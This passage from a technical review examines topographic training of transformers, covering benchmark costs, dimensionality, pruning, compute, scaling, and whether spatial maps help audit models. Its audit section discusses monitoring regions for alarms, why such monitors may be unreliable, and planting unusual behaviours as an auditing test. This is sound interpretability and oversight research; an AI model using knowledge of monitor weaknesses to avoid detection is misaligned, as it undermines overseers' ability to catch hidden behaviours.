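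Training also ended earlier for models with the weak penalty, after about 67 passes through the data instead of 87. This is poor evidence of faster learning, because training stopped once validation accuracy had not improved for 15 passes, and when that happens depends partly on chance.

### Why Topo-Omni lost nothing

Topo-Omni scored slightly higher on OmniBench than both of its controls, but none of the differences was significant. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that topography came "at no measurable cost".

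Of the benchmark's 1,142 questions, Topo-Omni answered 500 correctly, the control fine-tuned without the spatial penalty answered 499, and the original Qwen model answered 495. The differences were slightly larger for individual types of sound. Topo-Omni scored 1.5 points higher than the fine-tuned control on sound events and 0.9 points, or one question, lower on music.

Topo-Omni and the original model were both right or both wrong on 1,119 questions, 98% of the total. Topo-Omni alone was right on 14 questions, and the original alone was right on 9. These counts follow from Topo-Omni's five-question lead and the reported p-value of 0.405 from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one model answered correctly. No other split fits both figures.

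Such close agreement makes a hidden loss of several points on this benchmark very unlikely, and suggests that the spatial penalty hardly changed how the underlying model computes its answers. We would expect this if most of the spatial organisation came from the projections onto the sheet and back, which cancel each other. TopoLM had no such projections and learned language under the penalty from the start, so Topo-Omni's result doesn't show that TopoLM's loss in performance would disappear in a larger model.

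OmniBench concerns images and sounds, as the fine-tuning videos did, so tests of coding, mathematics or long documents could give a different result.

### Lower dimensionality

Some researchers argue that topography also improves a model. One of the claimed gains is a lower effective dimensionality, which measures how many independent patterns a layer's activations contain. Deb and colleagues calculate it as

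effective dimensionality = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal component. If four components have variance 1 each, the result is 4² / 4 = 4. If one has variance 4 and the others have none, it is 4² / 4² = 1.

Two units with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 have components with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so their effective dimensionality is 4 / 3.28 ≈ 1.22. For n units of equal variance, the formula becomes

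effective dimensionality = n / (1 + (n − 1)·m)

where m is the average squared correlation between pairs of units. In a layer with 3,072 hidden units, raising m from 0.01 to 0.02 would cut the effective dimensionality from 97 to 49. A penalty that makes neighbours more alike will therefore tend to lower it.

Effective dimensionality does not depend on the order of the units, so rearranging the units of a finished network could make its map smoother but would not change its effective dimensionality. A lower value therefore confirms that topographic training changed the representations themselves.

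Deb and colleagues asked whether dimensionality falls because of topography or because topographic models perform worse. Across their models, dimensionality was significantly related to smoothness but not to performance. Part of the relation with smoothness is true by construction, because both measures depend on the correlations between units. The lack of a significant relation with performance is also weak evidence, because they trained only nine language models. Ranka and colleagues offer better support for topography as the cause. At α = 0.1, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 158, although accuracy did not fall.

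Lower dimensionality leaves fewer patterns to study for someone inspecting the layer, but the missing patterns may have carried distinctions that the model needs. Deb and colleagues present low dimensionality as a brain-like property and write that models with lower dimensionality predict the high-level visual cortex better. For this claim they cite Elmoznino and Bonner's *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, whose title states the opposite.

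### Pruning and shrinking the sheet

The second claimed gain is efficiency. Deb and colleagues set a growing share of each model's smallest weights to zero, without retraining. Performance fell in all models, but less in the topographic ones, for both the image networks and GPT-Neo.

They infer that topographic models have sparser weights, with more of the total concentrated in a few large ones. Redundancy could also contribute, since damage to one unit matters less if several of its neighbours do nearly the same job. Deleting weights at random would help distinguish these explanations, because redundant units should tolerate that too, while a model that depends on a few large weights should not. An ordinary model trained with L1 regularisation, a standard way to prepare a network for pruning, would also be a useful comparison.

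Deb and colleagues also laid out each topographic layer's weights on its sheet and reduced the sheet's height and width, as one shrinks a digital photo. Reducing these layers by 80% cut GPT-Neo's parameters by 19%, from 125.6 to 102.3 million, and models with strong topography largely kept their performance.

The overall saving is much smaller than 80% because only the first matrix of each MLP shrinks. Across 12 blocks, these matrices contain 12 × 768 × 3,072 ≈ 28 million weights, so shrinking them by 80% saves about 23 million.

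Shrinking a topographic model works because it merges neighbouring neurons with similar weights. Neurons in an ordinary model are in random order, so merging neighbours averages unrelated weights and does much more damage.

TopoLoss trains for this property, because the blurring step in its loss keeps only a ninth of the values on each sheet. An 80% reduction keeps a fifth, so it is milder than the shrinking in the loss. The models tolerate this reduction, which shows that the penalty worked as designed.

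The full-size model also contained many nearly redundant units, since a layer can lose four fifths of its first matrix with little damage. To show a real gain in efficiency, the shrunken model would have to beat an ordinary model that started with 102.3 million parameters and had the same training. It would also have to compete with established ways of compressing ordinary models, which don't depend on merging grid neighbours. Shrinking a control whose units have no meaningful order doesn't test either.

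Redundancy could help interpretability, because a researcher could study one unit and assume its neighbours do much the same, but it also makes ablating single units less informative.

### Extra computation

Few of these papers report how much the spatial penalty adds to training time. Deb and colleagues mention "a mere 1-2% performance overhead", which could refer to training time or to accuracy. Training time is more likely, because the remark follows a sentence about how easily the method fits into existing code, and because a general claim of 1-2% lower accuracy would conflict with the drops of 3% and 25% in ResNet-18. The figure is plausible for training time because TopoLoss needs only the weights and is calculated once per training step, however much text the batch contains.

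TopoLM's spatial loss is calculated from activations, so the computation it requires grows with the amount of text. For each token, the correlations in one neighbourhood of 121 units take about 121² multiplications, and the 120 neighbourhoods on all sheets together take 1.8 million. The model has roughly 125 million weights and uses each about once per token, so the spatial loss adds about 1.4% to the arithmetic. Correlating all pairs of units would have added about 12%. The actual slowdown may be larger, since graphics processors handle many small calculations less efficiently than a few large ones. Rathi and colleagues report five days on four A100 processors but don't say how much of that time the spatial loss took.

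The search for a good penalty weight probably takes more compute. Each candidate weight needs at least a short training run, and Rathi and colleagues describe their search as extensive. If ten candidates each needed a tenth of a full run, the search would double the total compute.

Soligo and colleagues found that BIMT increased training time by 17% in small networks. Binhuraib and colleagues trained Topoformer-BERT for 12 hours. If the control was also trained for 12 hours, any slowdown from the spatial operations would have reduced how much training the Topoformer completed in that time, and its lower GLUE score would already include that effect.

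Most of this overhead ends with training. Once trained, TopoLM and the TopoLoss models run exactly like ordinary transformers. In a Topoformer, a developer can multiply the fixed pooling matrix into the query weights so that pooling takes no extra step. Topo-Omni's projections do add computation. A standard transformer block with a residual stream of d coordinates has about 12d² weights, and the two d × d matrices that map to the sheet and back add about a sixth to that. Since the two mappings cancel, a developer could remove them for everyday use and put them back to inspect the model.

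### What happens at larger sizes

The largest language models in the table trained from scratch with a spatial penalty have about 125 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of moderate size, has 64 times as many. Topo-Omni has 3 billion, but its abilities come from ordinary training. Deb and colleagues expect that TopoLoss can be applied to larger architectures without difficulty, while AlKhamissi and colleagues consider it an open question what effect their spatial loss would have with much more training data.

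The capability lost to a locality penalty could shrink or grow with model size. A larger layer has more spare units, so it can tolerate some near-duplicates. But a larger model also learns more features, with more relations between them, and each unit on a flat grid still has only eight direct neighbours, so fitting these relations onto the grid might reduce capability more.

Small-scale results don't settle how much the penalties reduce capability, partly because the same penalty coefficient, α, can have different effects in different models. Ranka and colleagues note that the strength of their penalty depends on the size of the model's weights, so they rescaled α for their smaller model. Someone who kept α fixed while enlarging the model could weaken the penalty and wrongly conclude that it harms larger models less.

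A better study would train ordinary and topographic models at several sizes, say 30, 125 and 500 million parameters, on the same text and with several random seeds. It would adjust the penalty at each size until the maps were equally well organised, then estimate how large an ordinary model has to be to match each topographic model's loss. If a 500-million-parameter topographic model matched an ordinary one with 480 million, the layout would have the same effect on loss as removing 4% of the parameters. If the match were at 300 million, the figure would be 40%, which few developers would accept without a large benefit in return.

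## Whether a map helps to audit a model

An auditor may not know which of a model's units matter, or even which behaviour to look for. Binhuraib and colleagues argue that spatial organisation makes the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than modern neural networks, and a topographic transformer might share this advantage. The evidence so far is indirect. The papers on the Topoformer, TopoLM, Topo-Omni and the ViT-S models describe research models, and none of them reports an audit.

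A map could help with at least four audit tasks:

- finding the units behind a known behaviour
- discovering behaviours that nobody thought to test
- watching a region while people use the model
- removing a capability by switching off a region

### What a map could add

A map could shorten the search for relevant units. A TopoLM sheet has 784 units, so testing them one by one takes 784 ablations. If the relevant units form a patch, an auditor could first switch off 16 blocks of 49 units, one at a time, and then test only the units in the block that has an effect, which takes 65 ablations in total. This fails if the relevant units are scattered over many blocks or if effects within a block cancel out.

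Patches would also let the auditor study groups of units, which is useful when neighbouring units do much the same job and switching off one changes little.

Another argument for a topographic map is that it is part of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. Ranka and colleagues present topographic training as a low-compute complement to such tools. But the developer must have trained the model this way. An auditor given an ordinary model could fine-tune a copy with a spatial penalty, but would then be inspecting a slightly different model.

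Researchers can also make a map without topographic training by arranging a finished model's hidden units on a grid by similarity. Ranka and colleagues list a comparison with such a layout as future work. That comparison would show how much the spatial penalty adds beyond sorting alone.

### Finding the units behind a known behaviour

A map would help to audit a model only if the important units lay in a few patches and an auditor could find them faster with the map than with existing methods. No result shows this. When Ranka and colleagues selected units by activation, for example, the units were hardly closer together than in the control.

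Existing methods are already fast. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the hidden MLP units that make Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open model, choose the right verb form. They used pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much higher the model scored "are" than "is". They then gave each unit a score:

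score = (activation on the first input − activation on the second) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the difference between the two verbs depends on the unit. Arora and colleagues calculate it with linear approximations of the model's non-linear steps. If a unit's activation is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

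The units with the highest scores form the circuit. To test it, the researchers set all other units to their average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (result with the circuit − result with nothing) / (result of the full model − result with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also did the reverse and removed only the circuit, in which case the same fraction should drop to 0.

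A circuit of about 200 units scored close to perfect on both tests, averaged over four kinds of sentence. That is fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the roughly 459,000 hidden MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

One backward pass through the network scores all the units for an input, which makes cutting the number of ablations from 784 to 65 much less valuable. The scores are approximate, but the final test uses the original model.

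A map might still help with grouping neurons. Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits contain too many neurons to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways to cluster them. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 important units. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the model's top answer. A single unit from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

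These groups extend across layers. The two "Texas" units are in layers 6 and 21, so a model with a separate sheet for each layer would put them on different sheets. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that TopoLM's separate sheets also limit simulations of electrical stimulation, because the current could not spread from one sheet to another.

Topo-Omni's single sheet only partly solves this problem, because units 15 layers apart would still be far from each other on it. Closeness also could not show most of the connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A grid of 1,000 units has fewer than 4,000 pairs of direct neighbours, so nearly all of these connections would join units that are not adjacent. An auditor who wants to know how information flows therefore has to trace connections,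 even with a map.

### Discovering behaviours that nobody thought to test

To help with an audit, a map would have to show a distinct patch before anyone had chosen a contrast. A selectivity map can't do this, because it shows only the contrast the researchers chose. The auditor would also need a way to find out what the patch does.

Rathi and colleagues suggest finding clusters automatically from a model's responses to a large amount of text, but they propose this for planning brain experiments and have not tried it. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for new categories with Topo-Omni, but their search did not use the layout.

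One could collect the passages that activate each patch most and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. Earlier researchers did something similar for single units in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They had a language model write 20 descriptions of each unit and kept the one that best allowed another model to predict the unit's activations. With one description per patch of 49 units, a model of this size would need about 9,400 descriptions instead of 459,000.

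This would work only if the units in a patch share a recognisable meaning. A smooth map doesn't guarantee that, and the main patterns in Topoformer-BERT had no obvious meaning. A pattern without an obvious name may still be real, and an auditor can investigate it further, but any unsupervised method can also provide a list of places to look.

Behaviours with unusual triggers are among those an auditor most wants to find, but rare behaviours are a particular problem for penalties based on activations. TopoLM calculates correlations over batches of about 49,000 tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in a million appears in only about one batch in 20. The other batches provide no information about where that feature's units should be. TopoLoss compares weights, so its penalty doesn't depend on the batch. However, it might blur rare features, because the penalty applies at every training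 step, while the task loss counteracts it only when the feature helps with the text in the current batch.

Sparse autoencoders need no chosen contrast either. They produce a list of features, and an auditor can browse the texts that activate each one. Researchers can also arrange the features by similarity afterwards, which gives a map without changing the model. Arora and colleagues point out several weaknesses of these tools. Part of the activations remains unexplained, and one concept may split into several features. A feature can also fail to activate when it should because a narrower one activates instead. For instance, a "city" feature may not activate on London if London has its own feature. Training the autoencoder also takes extra computation, which adds up when following a model throughout its training.

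A fair test would be to hide several unusual behaviours in a topographic model and give two groups of auditors the same tools and time. One group would see the real map, and the other would see a map with the units' positions shuffled. If the first group found more of the behaviours, the layout would explain the difference.

### Watching a region during use

A developer might want to monitor a region and set off an alarm when its activity rises. For this to work, the region would have to respond reliably to the behaviour in question and rarely to anything else. No topographic study has measured how often such an alarm would be right.

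The available selectivity values are not encouraging. Topo-Omni's face region, for example, has 339 units and a d′ of only 0.36. Averaging many units should produce a clearer signal, but only if their random fluctuations are largely independent. If n units each have a selectivity of d′ and the correlation between their fluctuations is ρ, the selectivity of their average is

d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

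The last column below gives the share of faces that a monitor would detect if it raised a false alarm for 1% of other clips, assuming normally distributed responses.

| Correlation ρ | d′ of the average of 339 units | Faces detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | Nearly all |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% |

Spatial penalties tend to raise the correlation between neighbouring units, so the training that makes a region compact can also make its average activation a less reliable warning signal. A classifier trained on the whole layer could do better without using the units' positions, because it can weigh units differently and cancel out some of the shared fluctuations.

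A monitor also has to cover every place where the behaviour can arise. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for visual regions only in the vision encoder. Without this restriction, selective regions appeared in the language module too.

### Removing a capability

Removing a dangerous capability by switching off a region requires the region to contain the whole capability and little else. Neuroscientists use a strict test called a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but not B, and damage to another impairs B but not A.

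The closest result comes from suppressing Topo-Omni's face units. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues chose these units by their selectivity rather than their position on the map, and reported only one half of a double dissociation.

Also, all the suppressed units were in the vision encoder. Written text goes directly to the language module, so the model could probably still answer written questions about faces. Removing knowledge of how to make a weapon would require blocking every route to it. The removal would also have to survive later fine-tuning, whereas the Topo-Omni experiment changed activations only temporarily.

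Dangerous knowledge may also be harder to isolate than faces. If a cluster responds to chemistry in general, switching it off would disable the model's knowledge of school chemistry along with its knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

### Functions spread over many units

Switching off a region can separate two functions only if they use different units. Suppose unit A's activation is f + g and unit B's is f − g, where f and g are the values that two functions depend on. Switching off either unit damages both functions, wherever the units are on the sheet. The functions can still be separated as directions, which are weighted combinations of units, because half the sum of the two activations is f and half of A's activation minus B's is g.

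Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how common this is. They tried to divide each network's activations into one part for each of two functions, plus a remainder. They first allowed only reordering the units and assigning each to a part, then rotations, and finally any invertible linear map within certain limits.

| Network | Measure (higher is better) | Reordering | Rotation | Invertible map |
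|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network for cognitive tasks | Strength of double dissociation | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Swin-Base, a vision transformer | Separation of style | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base | Separation of content | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Language model | Separation of grammar | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Language model | Separation of meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

For Swin-Base, the style value compares how many of an image's nearest neighbours share its style in the style part and in the content part. A value of 1 means no separation, so reordering achieved almost nothing. For the language model, 0 means no separation and 1 is the maximum. (The paper names this model as Pythia 410M in one place and GPT-2 XL in another.)

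Arranging a trained network's units on a grid only reorders them, so no such map of Swin-Base's final representation could put style and content in clearly separate regions. An auditor who knows which functions to separate can use a linear transformation instead, without retraining the model.

The evidence is strongest for the recurrent network, because it is the only one in which Saha and colleagues switched off the parts and measured task performance. The abstract also mentions ablation in vision and language models, but for these the paper compares nearest neighbours. Saha and colleagues say the separation of meaning in the language test is less surprising because paraphrases often share many words. Their method also needs pairs of examples that differ in a chosen way, so, like a contrast map, it can't reveal functions that nobody thought of.

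Topographic training could in principle avoid the problem by changing the weights so that functions correspond to groups of units. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) reports that the components of topographic models' responses matched those of the human auditory cortex more closely than those of non-topographic models did. This suggests that the training changes more than the layout. But a closer match with the brain doesn't show that different patches handle different functions, and single units didn't become more selective in Ranka and colleagues' vision transformers.

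Topo-Omni offers another possible solution. The matrix between its residual stream and its sheet is invertible, so single units on the sheet can in principle represent directions in the stream. But the spatial loss trains this matrix for smoothness, not for separating functions. One could add an objective like that of Saha and colleagues and check whether chosen functions then occupy separate regions.

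The choice of units also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller among the MLP's hidden units than among its outputs. They suspect that single hidden units are meaningful because the MLP's non-linear function acts on each one separately. Saha and colleagues mostly studied the averaged output of a late layer, so their results don't contradict those of Arora and colleagues. The objection about directions is therefore probably less serious for TopoLoss language models, which place hidden units on the sheet, than for TopoLM, which places outputs there.

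### Sparse weights instead of positions

Gao and colleagues made transformers easier to trace by removing almost all connections, without giving units positions. Their clearest result for auditing comes from a model that closes lists in Python code, which requires one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another. They found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and uses this average to determine how deeply the list is nested.

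This explanation predicts two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average so that the model writes only one. Both predictions were correct, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. An auditor wants predictions like these about inputs that nobody has tested. The nearest equivalent from spatial training is the flaw that Soligo and colleagues found in their Pong network.

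Sparse weights might also help with discovery. The four main parts of the circuit that chooses quotation marks have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They expect the bracket circuit to be difficult to trace this way, because its six main channels have 283 connections.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. TopoLM's 11.5% higher perplexity is a small loss by comparison, but spatial penalties have not produced an explanation of a language model's behaviour as detailed as the one for brackets.

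Gao and colleagues are also trying to apply their method to existing models. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team suggests training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would let an auditor study one kind of behaviour in a large model without retraining the large model.
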